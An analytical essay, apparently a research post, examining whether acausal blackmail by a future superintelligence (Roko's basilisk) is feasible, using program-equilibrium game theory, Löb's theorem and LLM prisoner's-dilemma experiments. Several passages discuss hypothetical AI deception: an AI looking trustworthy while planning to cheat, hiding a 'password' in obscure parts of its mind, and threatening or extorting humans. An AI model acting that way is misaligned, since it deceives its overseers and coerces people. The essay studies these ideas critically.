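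Even this weaker requirement is hard to meet. A payment made today can depend on an AI's choice in the distant future only if something available today differs according to what that choice will be. In the case of Alice and Bob, that was Bob's source code, and two programs that can read each other's code can sometimes prove what the other will do. A future superintelligence has no code to read yet, and nothing observed so far is known to differ between AIs that would punish people and AIs that wouldn't.

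In Soares's example, the AI also works against the person inspecting it. Soares argues that an AI that means to keep its word has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but that any AI has a stronger reason to look trustworthy while planning to cheat. It could even hide a password in parts of its mind that humans find obscure. Another superintelligence could read the password, so the AI would know to deal honestly with it and could cheat everyone who missed the password. An AI that does not exist yet can't arrange its mind to fool people in 2014 or 2026. In this respect, a person thinking about a future AI is slightly better off than one looking at an AI in a box, although they also have much less to look at.

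Premise 4, that the target needs detailed knowledge, is less secure than premise 3. The target would need Raemon's planet-sized brain if simulating an AI were the only way to predict it. But later in the same post, Raemon summarises the work of Andrew Critch, a researcher who expects acausal deals to rely mostly on short proofs about what agents would agree to, because simulations take so much computation. Raemon offers this as reassurance, but one reader replied that it made the whole thing "a bit more scary". The reader had a point, because a human can follow a short proof. But a proof still needs true premises about the AI in question, so Critch's view changes what kind of knowledge the target needs and doesn't show that the target has it.

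Soares himself concedes that one agent can predict another without knowing everything about it. In *Notes on can you control the past*, he describes a predictor that can't work out what a person will draw but can easily work out whether that person will take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it only needs to know how the person handles one simple decision. Humans might similarly predict one decision of a superintelligence while understanding almost nothing else about it. The most serious objection to premise 4 is that such coarse knowledge would be enough.

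If premise 4 is right about how much detail the target needs, premise 5 is easy to accept. No superintelligence existed in 2014 for anyone to study. One commenter on LessWrong suggests that people who worry they have thought about the subject too much should ask whether they have done anything that looks like mathematics. To be in danger, they would need a model of a specific AI that included its model of them. Their model would have to be good enough to show whether the AI could tell that they could predict whether it would follow through. The commenter argues that someone who has only done "handwavy philosophy" isn't close to this, and that the AI would know it. In *Is acausal extortion possible*, another commenter calls the barriers to knowledge "severe" because people don't even know whether other possible worlds exist. That argument concerns blackmail from other worlds, and it applies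 less to an AI that people on Earth may build.

Yudkowsky may once have been more optimistic about what humans could know. In the comments on Soares's essay, Wei Dai recalled Yudkowsky saying about fifteen years earlier that smart players should cooperate even in rounds where nobody could check on them, because less capable players would predict it if they planned to defect. Dai took this to mean that a human could cooperate with a superintelligence in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant a player as limited as a human. Dai was not persuaded, and quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky seemed to be discussing how Dai would reason about a smart player. Despite this disagreement, neither of them now thinks that humans can make such predictions. Another participant thought an AI would be eager to trade with people who could reliably predict it, but said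 that learning to do so might be harder than giving the AI human values.

Soares draws a similar conclusion about trade. Anybody who understood an AI well enough to be sure it would keep a bargain could probably use that understanding to build a friendly AI, and so would not need to bargain. This is a good reason to expect that people who could expose themselves to blackmail would have better options, though those options would not stop somebody who wanted to be blackmailed.

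### Could an AI be certain enough?

The threshold for sensitivity came up in a LessWrong thread whose author, plainly worried, had asked for an extremely strong argument against acausal extortion. The thread postdates Raemon's 2023 post, which its author mentions having read. The commenter who proposed the mathematics test also described "a past round of argument" in which somebody objected that an AI might follow through even if there was only a small probability that punishing them was worthwhile. The objector asked whether an AI could really push that probability below something like one in 10²⁴. According to the commenter, Nate Soares answered, "Flatly: yes."

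This second-hand report seems to be a loose memory of the 2022 essay, part of which is a conversation Soares wrote between himself and an imaginary opponent. The opponent has given up on half of the universe and asks whether an AI might at least leave humanity one star system. That would take only about one part in 10²⁴ of what the AI has. The opponent then asks whether Soares is claiming that the AI could be that sure the person was not sensitive to whether it would pay. Soares answers, "Frankly: yes". The original question was whether an AI would pay people, but the commenter changed it to whether an AI would punish them.

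The figure comes from the same kind of calculation as before. If the AI gives up a fraction *f* of the universe to keep its bargain, it gets (1 − *f*) with probability *r*₁. If it cheats, it gets everything with probability *r*₀. Keeping the bargain is better when *r*₁ − *r*₀ is greater than *f* × *r*₁. If the AI gives up one star system and the person is almost certain to open the box, the sensitivity has to be above roughly one in 10²⁴.

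Soares says yes, arguing that this degree of certainty takes less evidence than people imagine. He compares it to correctly predicting about 75 coin tosses (the exact figure is nearer 80), since each correct prediction halves the remaining doubt. He thinks a superintelligence could collect that much evidence if it used a star's worth of resources to study how humans work. It could scan the person's brain, or notice that they had missed the password. He concedes that a human's chance of reading an AI's mind correctly is better than one in 10²⁴. But he argues that a person who succeeded would leave traces, and that in the far likelier case where they failed, the AI could see that they had been looking in the wrong place.

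That is a good answer to part of the worry, because an AI can investigate each person instead of assuming that everyone has the same tiny chance of being sensitive. But it may have much less evidence in the basilisk case. The person in Soares's example is standing in front of the AI, while someone who gave away their savings in 2014 might be long dead by the time a superintelligence investigated them, leaving only bank records and some old forum posts. The AI could be very confident that this person had never read its code, since the code did not exist yet. It would be harder to rule out that they had reached a correct general theory of what AIs like it do, and that this had slightly affected whether they paid.

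The AI would also have to be certain about what counts as a dependence between its own choice and someone else's. A commenter on the essay suggests that this could vary between AIs, as goals do. Some might see a connection only with near-perfect copies of themselves, and others with almost anything that reasons in a vaguely similar way. The commenter doubts that humans could exploit such weak connections, and compares their effect to shuffling a deck of cards that is already in random order. That seems right for a connection that is as likely to lower the chance of payment as to raise it. But this is only a reason to expect the effects to cancel out on average, and they would have to cancel almost exactly to leave a net effect as small as 10⁻²⁴.

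A more basic limit of Soares's answer is that it assumes people are not sensitive to what a superintelligence would do, which the five premises were meant to establish. He says that a superintelligence could become this confident "in a true fact", meaning the fact that the person was not sensitive. If the person was indeed not sensitive, the AI can probably find out, and small doubts won't give it a reason to punish anyone. The figure of 10⁻²⁴ also doesn't apply to threats, because it comes from what a star system is worth. The threshold for a threat could be higher or lower, depending on how much one person's help is worth to the AI and how few resources it needs to punish them.

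The strongest published criticism of Soares's essay is also about very small amounts. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum agrees with him that decision theory gives an AI no reason to hand over a large part of the universe, but thinks an AI with bad goals is still fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. The reviewer complains that Soares argues about half of the universe for most of the essay and discusses the small fractions only at the end, where he "almost seems to admit" that they are plausible. The reviewer also doubts that anyone's disagreement about small fractions depends on the arguments Soares gives.

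This criticism weakens Soares's conclusion about how humanity would fare more than it weakens the infeasibility claim. One familiar reason to expect small gifts, given by the commenter in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that an AI might care slightly about humans. Such an AI would be less inclined to torture them. The criticism does apply to the habit of treating a very small incentive as no incentive. Soares needs human sensitivity to be below the relevant threshold, and his essay offers only what he calls a guess that it is.

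### The obstacles Yudkowsky kept to himself

If the further obstacles that Yudkowsky declined to describe in 2014 exist and are sound, the infeasibility claim could still hold even if one of the five premises is false.

Yudkowsky's unpublished arguments about other obstacles to blackmail deserve some weight, but not much. He had thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone, and he had a consistent reason for keeping quiet, since he believed that people should never explain why a dangerous idea fails in case somebody repairs it. But he would have had the same reason to keep quiet if the arguments were weak, and he also wanted to calm people down. The worried user who started the LessWrong thread lists these arguments among the grounds for the site's consensus, and suspects that Yudkowsky may have mentioned them to stop people thinking about the basilisk. There is no evidence that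 he did, but nobody can rule it out by examining the arguments, because he never published them.

Soares's essay gives some idea of what they might be. He listed the obstacles to trade that he could think of in five minutes and showed the list to Yudkowsky, who quickly added two more. The published obstacles include finding out exactly what the AI is offering, explaining to it what humans want, and the risk that a rival AI will offer it a better deal. Some of these would also be obstacles to blackmail, since someone who wants to be blackmailed has to know what the AI demands, and a rival AI might demand the opposite. The difficulty of explaining human wishes would not matter, because the victim of a threat asks only to be left alone.

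Yudkowsky may or may not have had these obstacles in mind, but they can be examined, and most of them also concern things that humans don't know. If a person could learn enough about a future AI to tell its threats from its bluffs, they might well learn what it wanted in the same way. Obstacles that are likely to be overcome together provide less protection than their number suggests.

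## How computer programs can verify each other's threats

Alice could check Bob's threat because she had his source code. Economists and computer scientists have studied games between programs that read each other since the 1980s, and in some of these games one program can prove what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) showed how. So Yudkowsky had a precise example of sufficient knowledge in mind the same year he claimed that nobody knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to blackmail by a superintelligence.

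### Games between programs

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses its player's move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs that LessWrong uses, two players who both submit this program get $10 each. A player who switches to anything else meets defection and gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them down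 to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this result.

Comparing text is a fragile way to cooperate, though. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that both copies would defect if one had an irrelevant comment in its code, or if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Alice needs to work out what Bob's code does, because if she relied on matching text, she would pay one version of Bob and ignore an equally dangerous version with an extra comment.

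### Programs that run each other

Alice can try to find out what Bob will do by running his program, but if his program decides by running hers, the two programs will keep running each other and never finish.

More computing power would not let two programs always predict each other perfectly. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives the example of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both could predict perfectly, whichever player was going to lose would switch, so no pair of definite choices fits both predictions. The paper avoids this contradiction with a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and sometimes answers at random.

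Randomness also gives a remedy that is easy to program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019 and describes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every program above it copies that move. If ε is 1%, the chain has 99 simulations on average. In LessWrong's version of the game, a player who always defects against this program gets 1 + 14ε dollars on average, which is less than $10 if ε is below about 64%.

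The same method would work for a threat. Suppose Alice's program pays immediately 1% of the time. Otherwise it runs Bob's program and pays only if he would follow through. Bob's program immediately commits to following through 1% of the time. Otherwise it runs Alice's program and commits only if she pays. Whichever program ends the chain of simulations, Alice pays and Bob commits to following through. If Bob always bluffed, Alice would pay only 1% of the time, so her sensitivity is 99 percentage points.

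### Programs that prove things about each other

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead of simulations. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. As long as everything provable from these axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so nobody can exploit it.

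When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both copies find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This outcome is hard to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it finds such a proof, and neither has any instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that in later talks to about 100 graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

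They do so because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it. Then, by the theorem, the system can prove the statement.

Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics, as an example. A system that could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true if it is provable could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. A reliable system therefore can't generally prove that what it proves is true. FairBot is a special case because its code directly implies that two copies will cooperate if there is a proof that they cooperate.

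### Alice and Bob as programs

Barasz and colleagues were interested in cooperation, so the blackmail programs below are an adaptation of theirs and not a result they published. In the simplest version:

- Alice pays if she can prove that Bob would follow through, and otherwise refuses.
- Bob commits to following through if he can prove that Alice pays, and otherwise bluffs.

Let *A* mean that Alice pays, let *B* mean that Bob would follow through, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". The argument takes five steps:

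1. □*B* → *A*, from Alice's code.
2. □*A* → *B*, from Bob's code.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), since a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from the first three steps.
5. *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem.

All of this is provable in Peano arithmetic, so Alice finds a proof that Bob would carry out his threat, and Bob finds a proof that she pays. She pays, and he would have punished her if she had refused.

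The argument relies mainly on Löb's theorem, whose proof shows why the reasoning isn't viciously circular. Logicians can construct a sentence *S* that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then Alice pays and Bob would follow through". Suppose *S* is provable. Then it is also provable that *S* is provable, and the two proofs together yield a proof that Alice pays and Bob would follow through. The programs would find that proof and act on it. So if *S* is provable, Alice pays and Bob would follow through. This conclusion is equivalent to *S*, so the argument proves *S*. Since *S* is provable, Alice pays and Bob would follow through.

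Critch and colleagues found this sentence hard to relate to the agents and hoped for a more illuminating proof of Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, reaches the same outcome without a self-referential sentence, though it does not prove the theorem. Let *E* stand for "*A* and *B*", and suppose both programs are changed so that each acts if it can prove □*E* → *E*. Their code then guarantees that □(□*E* → *E*) → *E*. Since *E* implies □*E* → *E*, a proof of *E* would give a proof of □*E* → *E*, and the programs would act, making *E* true. This proves □*E* → *E*, so the programs do act, and *E* is true.

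Punishing Alice gains Bob nothing once she has decided, but he cannot change his mind at the last moment, because a Bob who bluffed would have to be a different program from the one Alice read. Critch makes the same argument about two FairBots in separate rooms. A causal reasoner would advise one of them to defect just before the result appears, but no program with FairBot's code could do that. This reasoning also assumes that the formal system is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit for FairBot.

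Actual computers can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain number of characters. If the limit is too low, Alice and Bob prove nothing, so she refuses and he bluffs. Above some threshold, they find the proofs they need. To illustrate the scale, Critch and colleagues consider a program that always defects. Ten characters are too few to prove that it defects, but a billion, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough.

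Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order would take impractically long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues note that programs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Similarly, a human like Alice would not have to find the proof herself. Someone could give it to her, and she would only have to check it against Bob's code.

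### A Bob who follows through only when it pays

This first Bob is wasteful because he also follows through against a credulous payer, who would have paid a bluffer. FairBot similarly cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent treats a program that always defects.

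A prudent Bob would apply two tests and follow through only if Alice passed both:

- **Payment test:** there is a proof that Alice pays Bob.
- **Bluff test:** there is a proof that Alice would refuse to pay a program that always bluffs.

The bluff test needs a slightly stronger formal system than the payment test. To prove that a responsive Alice would refuse a bluffer, Bob has to prove that she will find no proof that the bluffer would follow through. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that the bluffer would follow through. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so Bob runs the bluff test in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic proves that the bluffer won't follow through, and given that assumption, it can't also prove that the bluffer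 will.

| Alice's program | Payment test | Bluff test | What Bob does | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous payer (always pays) | Passes | Fails | Bluffs | Pays |
| Refuser (never pays) | Fails | Passes | Bluffs | Keeps her money, unpunished |
| Responsive payer (pays if she can prove that Bob would follow through) | Passes | Passes | Follows through if she refuses | Pays |

The responsive payer's result still depends on Löb's theorem. Peano arithmetic can prove that she passes the bluff test in PA+1, so she can work out that Bob's decision depends only on the payment test. The five steps then apply as before.

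The bluff test is useful to Bob only if payers sometimes fail to pay, or if it costs something to stay ready to punish.

Prudent Bob might not be able to run on a real computer. Barasz and colleagues write that all their programs have versions with limited searches for which the theorems still hold, but eight years later Critch and colleagues listed whether PrudentBot has such a version as an open problem. Bob could try to avoid the problem by running Alice's program against a bluffer to see whether it pays. If Alice used random stopping, Bob would have to tolerate her occasionally paying the bluffer. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot has this kind of tolerance. It requires the opponent to defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with his randomly stopping program if θ is at most 1 − ε.

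Alice would do better to submit a refuser, because prudent Bob would leave her alone and she would keep her money. The responsive Alice and prudent Bob therefore do not form a program equilibrium, whereas two FairBots do. If Bob instead punished everyone who refused, whatever their code, a responsive Alice would have no reason to switch, as long as punishment was worse than paying. Bob would have no reason to switch either, since she would stop paying if he bluffed. So Alice pays in some equilibria and not in others, and the players can't work out which programs to submit just by reading each other's code. This question doesn't arise for the infeasibility claim, which concerns someone who has already decided to be a responsive payer.

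### When reading the code is not enough

Even with complete source code and unlimited searches, a real threat can fail because of what the programs do when they find no proof. Critch and colleagues compare FairBot with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this seemingly nicer program defect against each other because, by Löb's theorem, they find a proof of mutual defection, just as two FairBots find a proof of mutual cooperation.

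Applied to blackmail, there are four combinations:

| | Bob follows through only if he can prove that Alice pays | Bob follows through unless he can prove that Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays only if she can prove that Bob would follow through** | She pays a real threat | She refuses a real threat, and Bob punishes her |
| **Alice pays unless she can prove that Bob is bluffing** | She pays a bluff | She refuses a bluff |

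In the top right-hand case, Bob means his threat and Alice has his code, but she can't verify the threat because she would have to prove that Bob will find no proof of her refusal. Peano arithmetic can't prove any statement unprovable in Peano arithmetic, since it would then prove its own consistency. Alice therefore refuses. For the same reason, Bob can't prove that she will refuse, so he punishes her, which is the worst outcome for both of them.

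The bottom left-hand case resembles someone paying out of fear of a future AI. Alice pays because she can't rule out the threat. Bob can't prove that she will pay, and he bluffs.

These results are for unlimited searches. When searches are limited, it is harder to work out what happens if the two programs have different defaults. Critch and colleagues had to leave the equivalent question about the prisoner's dilemma open, even though both programs in it are only a few lines long. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled it four years later with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

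### What a person would still need

The five-step argument requires much more than a person has when thinking about a future superintelligence:

| Requirement | Two programs | A person and a future superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact source code | Each receives the other's | Nobody has written the AI's code, and a person has no source code to give |
| A shared formal language | Peano arithmetic is enough | A person can learn one, but nobody can describe either party in it |
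| Enough computation | Searches must exceed a certain length | The AI would probably have it, and a person could check a short proof |
| Readable code | The programs are short and simple | Unlikely if the AI resembles today's neural networks |
| Fixed code | The program that acts is the one the other read | Builders could change the AI, and people change their minds |

So the person has part of the shared language and part of the computation. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their results have no direct implications for dealings among people, whose ability to read each other bears "only the slightest analogy" to their setup. They thought governments and corporations might be closer to it, though not straightforwardly.

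Critch and colleagues are more hopeful about institutions. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling. A blackmailer and a willing victim could perhaps do the same, but each would have to exist in a form the other could inspect.

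Bob also needs to know about Alice, and he may not run until decades after she has read his code. A superintelligence might learn from bank records that she had refused to pay, but it could not learn from them whether she would have paid if she had known its threat was real. For that, it would need something closer to a working model of her.

Some of the requirements are weaker than the table suggests. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use formal systems that contradict each other, as long as those systems share a suitable core. Programs also don't need to be certain that their opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a program that tries to prove that its opponent will cooperate with at least probability *q*, and then cooperates with probability *q* itself. If *q* is 90%, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

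Code may not have to be readable if another program can run it. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, and they prefer simulation partly for that reason. But simulation is harder with more than two players. A program that usually simulates two others starts nearly two new simulations on average, and each of those starts nearly two more, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which keeps their simulations synchronized. Someone worried about several possible superintelligences would need a similar arrangement with all of them.

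*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes agents that watch each other's behaviour without reading any code. A device shows two agents a simulation of their own meeting, in which the simulated agents have first watched a simulation of their meeting, and so on. At each stage there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the device refuses to run another simulation. If there were only one simulation, an agent that had just watched it would know that it was in the real world and could safely defect. Similarly, Bob could bluff by carrying out his threat in the simulation Alice watched and then doing nothing in reality. With nested simulations, he could never tell whether he was in a simulation that someone was watching.

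Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, which makes cooperation possible. They add that an agent could also use it for extortion, for example by forcing the other agent to cooperate while itself defecting whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. So an agent can credibly threaten another agent that never sees its code. But the device must run a copy of each agent, and no copy of a future superintelligence exists.

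Recent experiments have also moved away from formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models write programs that play against each other, analysing and adapting to their opponents' code. This suggests that programs can usefully analyse each other's code without proving theorems about it.

Duclaux and colleagues change the requirements the most by allowing programs to have only partial information about each other. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to every program the opposing player might have submitted. This belief can depend closely or loosely on the one actually submitted. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that had more information about each other could sustain more cooperation.

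At one end of this scale, a player's belief identifies the opponent's program exactly, as in the games Tennenholtz described. At the other end, the belief is the same whatever program the opponent submitted, as in an ordinary game where neither player can read the other's program. Alice would then hold the same belief about Bob whether or not he was bluffing, so her sensitivity would be zero. Her sensitivity might not be zero if her belief depended even slightly on whether he was bluffing.

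## Whether a rough understanding of the future AI would be enough

Someone who never sees an AI's code might still hold a belief about it that depends slightly on whether it would bluff. Premise 4 of the argument for the infeasibility claim denies this by requiring detailed knowledge of the AI. The main objection to that premise comes from *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026 under the pseudonym Horosphere. Horosphere thinks a person only needs to understand one of the AI's decisions, and that this decision is simple.

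Horosphere drops Roko's assumption that the AI is benevolent. It can have almost any goal, as long as it can serve that goal better by existing. It then reasons roughly as follows:

1. Some people will work out that an AI like this might punish anyone who did not help to create it.
2. If it really would punish them, more of them will help.
3. It will then exist in more of the possible futures, so it should punish those who do not help.

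A superintelligence would know a lot about physics, engineering and human psychology, but Horosphere thinks hardly any of it would affect this decision. The short argument contains everything the decision depends on, and a human can follow it.

People often predict a single decision by someone they don't otherwise understand. A chess beginner who can't guess a grandmaster's next move can still be fairly sure that the grandmaster won't resign just before giving checkmate. Soares conceded the same point about Newcomb's predictor. If the decision to punish is this simple, predicting it doesn't require Raemon's planet-sized brain.

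### What a predictor has to know

Newcomb's problem is the best support for this objection, because people who face the two boxes can't inspect the predictor. The statistician Radford Neal lists the conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026). Participants must have strong evidence of the predictor's accuracy, but they may know little about how it works. Those who take one box do so because the predictor is accurate.

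The predictor's knowledge can be rough too. Neal argues that people could stage Newcomb's problem with present technology, though some philosophers regard it as science fiction. The predictor would use statistical patterns, perhaps involving a participant's age or school grades, and would be right often enough for the problem to arise. He thinks the predictor would need to simulate participants' thoughts only if its predictions had to be nearly perfect.

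This helps the objection more than it might seem to, because a person thinking about a future AI is in the predictor's position. The predictor acts first, based on a guess about what the player will do, and the player then decides whether to give up $1,000. Similarly, the person first decides whether to help, based on a guess about the AI, and the AI later decides whether to use resources on punishment. Taking one box starts to do better on average at 50.05% accuracy, where the million is only a tenth of a percentage point likelier to be there for a player who takes one box than for a player who takes both. Likewise, a person could predict the AI very badly and still give it a reason to follow through. If their help is worth a thousand times the resources needed to punish them, they would need to be only about a tenth of a percentage point likelier to help an AI that would punish them than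 one that wouldn't.

But even a bad predictor has to do better than chance, and Neal's predictor does so because it has data about people. He defines its accuracy by what an outside observer could establish, for example from how often it was right before. A future superintelligence has made no earlier decisions about punishing people that humans could learn from, and no human has a record of predicting machines like it. Neal quotes the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who challenged defenders of Newcomb's problem to explain how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities it requires. Neal has a reasonable answer for a predictor studying human beings, but nobody has one for humans studying superintelligences.

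A good theory can sometimes substitute for a track record. Engineers can predict that a bridge of a new design will stand because the physics they use has worked for other bridges. Horosphere's three steps would have to serve as the theory here, but they have never produced a prediction that anyone could check.

### Agreements that rest on short arguments

Critch gives a different reason to think that rough knowledge could be enough. In *Acausal normalcy*, an essay from 2023, he considers two civilisations that can never communicate. One cares about animal welfare and the other about beautiful paperclips. Each could do something for the other, with the first making some paperclips and the second giving some animals happy lives. Instead of simulating each other, each could write out a short argument about what both would accept, and Critch points out that Payor's lemma takes only six lines.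 (One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* replies that simulations can be cheap as well, since a simulator can fill in the result of the inner simulation instead of running it.)

Critch also thinks bargaining with one distant civilisation at a time would be inefficient. He would rather work out what a great many of them would value or tolerate, including norms against harming each other, and he compares this to moral philosophy. A human could make some progress on this question without knowing anything about a particular AI.

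Critch writes in *Acausal normalcy* that he knows of no powerful "information hazards" (ideas that harm people who learn them) about acausal trade that survive careful reasoning. He recommends looking for rules that nearly everyone could accept, and most agents would rather not be blackmailed. So a human who reasoned well about such rules might be more likely to conclude that AIs refrain from blackmail than that they practise it.

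Horosphere finds this comforting but doubts that the rules would protect humans. The AIs might apply them only to minds that can reason fluently about acausal deals, much as people who object to cruelty still eat animals. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* also compares humanity to foolish explorers entering a jungle whose customs were never meant for them.

Horosphere has to maintain that humans understand acausal reasoning well enough to be blackmailed but not well enough to be protected. Both can be true, just as a dog can respond to threats without understanding anybody's moral rules. But a dog learns which threats are real because its owner has carried some out, and humans have had no chance to learn this way from a superintelligence that does not yet exist.

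### An argument the AI can follow and then ignore

Even if a person knows the AI's reasoning in outline, the AI might not act on it. It could work through the same three steps as the person, conclude that they support punishment, and still not punish anyone. Horosphere describes this as thinking in a "sandbox", a sealed-off part of the AI's mind that does not control its actions.

A commenter on the April 2026 post recommended studying questions like this by writing the blackmailed agent as a computer program, with all its reasoning explicit, and then looking for mistakes. Horosphere had not tried this, citing a fear of becoming "more deeply entangled" and arguing that the decision depends on the proportions of many kinds of possible world, so no single example could settle it. That argument is fair about what one example can prove, but a very small program is enough to show why the sandbox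 matters.

Suppose the person's program contains the three steps but none of the AI's code, and usually gives in because it accepts the steps. Two AIs work through the same steps, but only one then punishes people who refuse. The person's program can't distinguish between them, so it gives in to both equally often, and the AI that doesn't punish does better. Understanding the argument therefore usually leads the person to give in even to an AI that wouldn't have punished them.

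Horosphere answers that, on a logical decision theory, the person and the AI are both asking whether it is rational for the AI to punish people. The AI can rationally discard the argument only if it was unsound, in which case the person was mistaken to believe it.

That is true, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound. People often believe unsound arguments, and someone who would believe this one whether or not the AI would punish them gives it no reason to do so. The weak step is the second one, that more people will help if the AI really would punish them. More people will help if they *believe* it would, so the second step is true only if their belief depends on what the AI would do, which is what Horosphere is trying to prove.

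Horosphere comes close to admitting this in the post, writing that if the answer to whether the AI should punish people is yes, it validates itself, but that the same might be true of no. If people could tell whether an AI would punish them, it would have a reason to do so, and they would be right to expect it. Otherwise it has no such reason, and they would be right to expect no punishment. Both situations are consistent, so a person can't work out which one they are in from the three steps alone. Programs like Alice's and Bob's avoid this problem because each has an instruction to act when it finds a certain proof, and the other can read that instruction.

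Horosphere leans towards thinking that a rough understanding of the future AI would be enough, because so many people remain disturbed by the basilisk even after reading the counterarguments. This seems to be evidence for the opposite conclusion, because if people stay frightened whatever anyone tells them, their fear probably does not depend on what a future AI would do.

Horosphere also suggests that an AI might be unable to consider punishing people without its thought being tied to the same thought in a human. That seems unlikely, because a novelist can work out why a character would commit a murder without becoming more likely to commit one. A superintelligence should be able to do the same.

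The objection still weakens premise 4 somewhat, because the knowledge required could be quite compact. If somebody had a short proof that every AI of a certain kind would follow through, and good evidence that the first superintelligence would be of that kind, they would not need to know much else about it. Someone who paid only because of that proof might be a responsive payer, but Horosphere's three steps are not such a proof.

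### What today's AI models reveal

Today's AI models could provide evidence about the first superintelligence, because its builders might use similar methods and training data, or even develop it from one of these models. Researchers can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like, which nobody could do in 2014.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

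| Model | Effect of a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% (in 70% of games), then went back to defecting |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

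These results show that some AIs already act on a connection they did not cause, which is the kind of reasoning an acausal threat depends on. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even when the score was 100%, much as causal decision theory recommends. Many of the other AIs treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same move.

But the experiment also shows how little one can infer from one model about the next. The nine models were all available at about the same time, yet they behaved differently. Small changes in the question also affected their behaviour. When Kundu and colleagues told Claude Haiku which test the score supposedly came from, it no longer went back to defecting at high scores. Some models cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that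 supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that later models may examine such scores more critically and behave differently.

Models also show a trend across generations, which is better evidence about their successors than any single model is. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its more capable models are more favourable to evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence of. An evidential reasoner takes one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Researchers who run a set of these tests reported on LessWrong that skill at decision theory and dislike of causal answers have a correlation of 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among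 OpenAI's, where 1 would be perfect.

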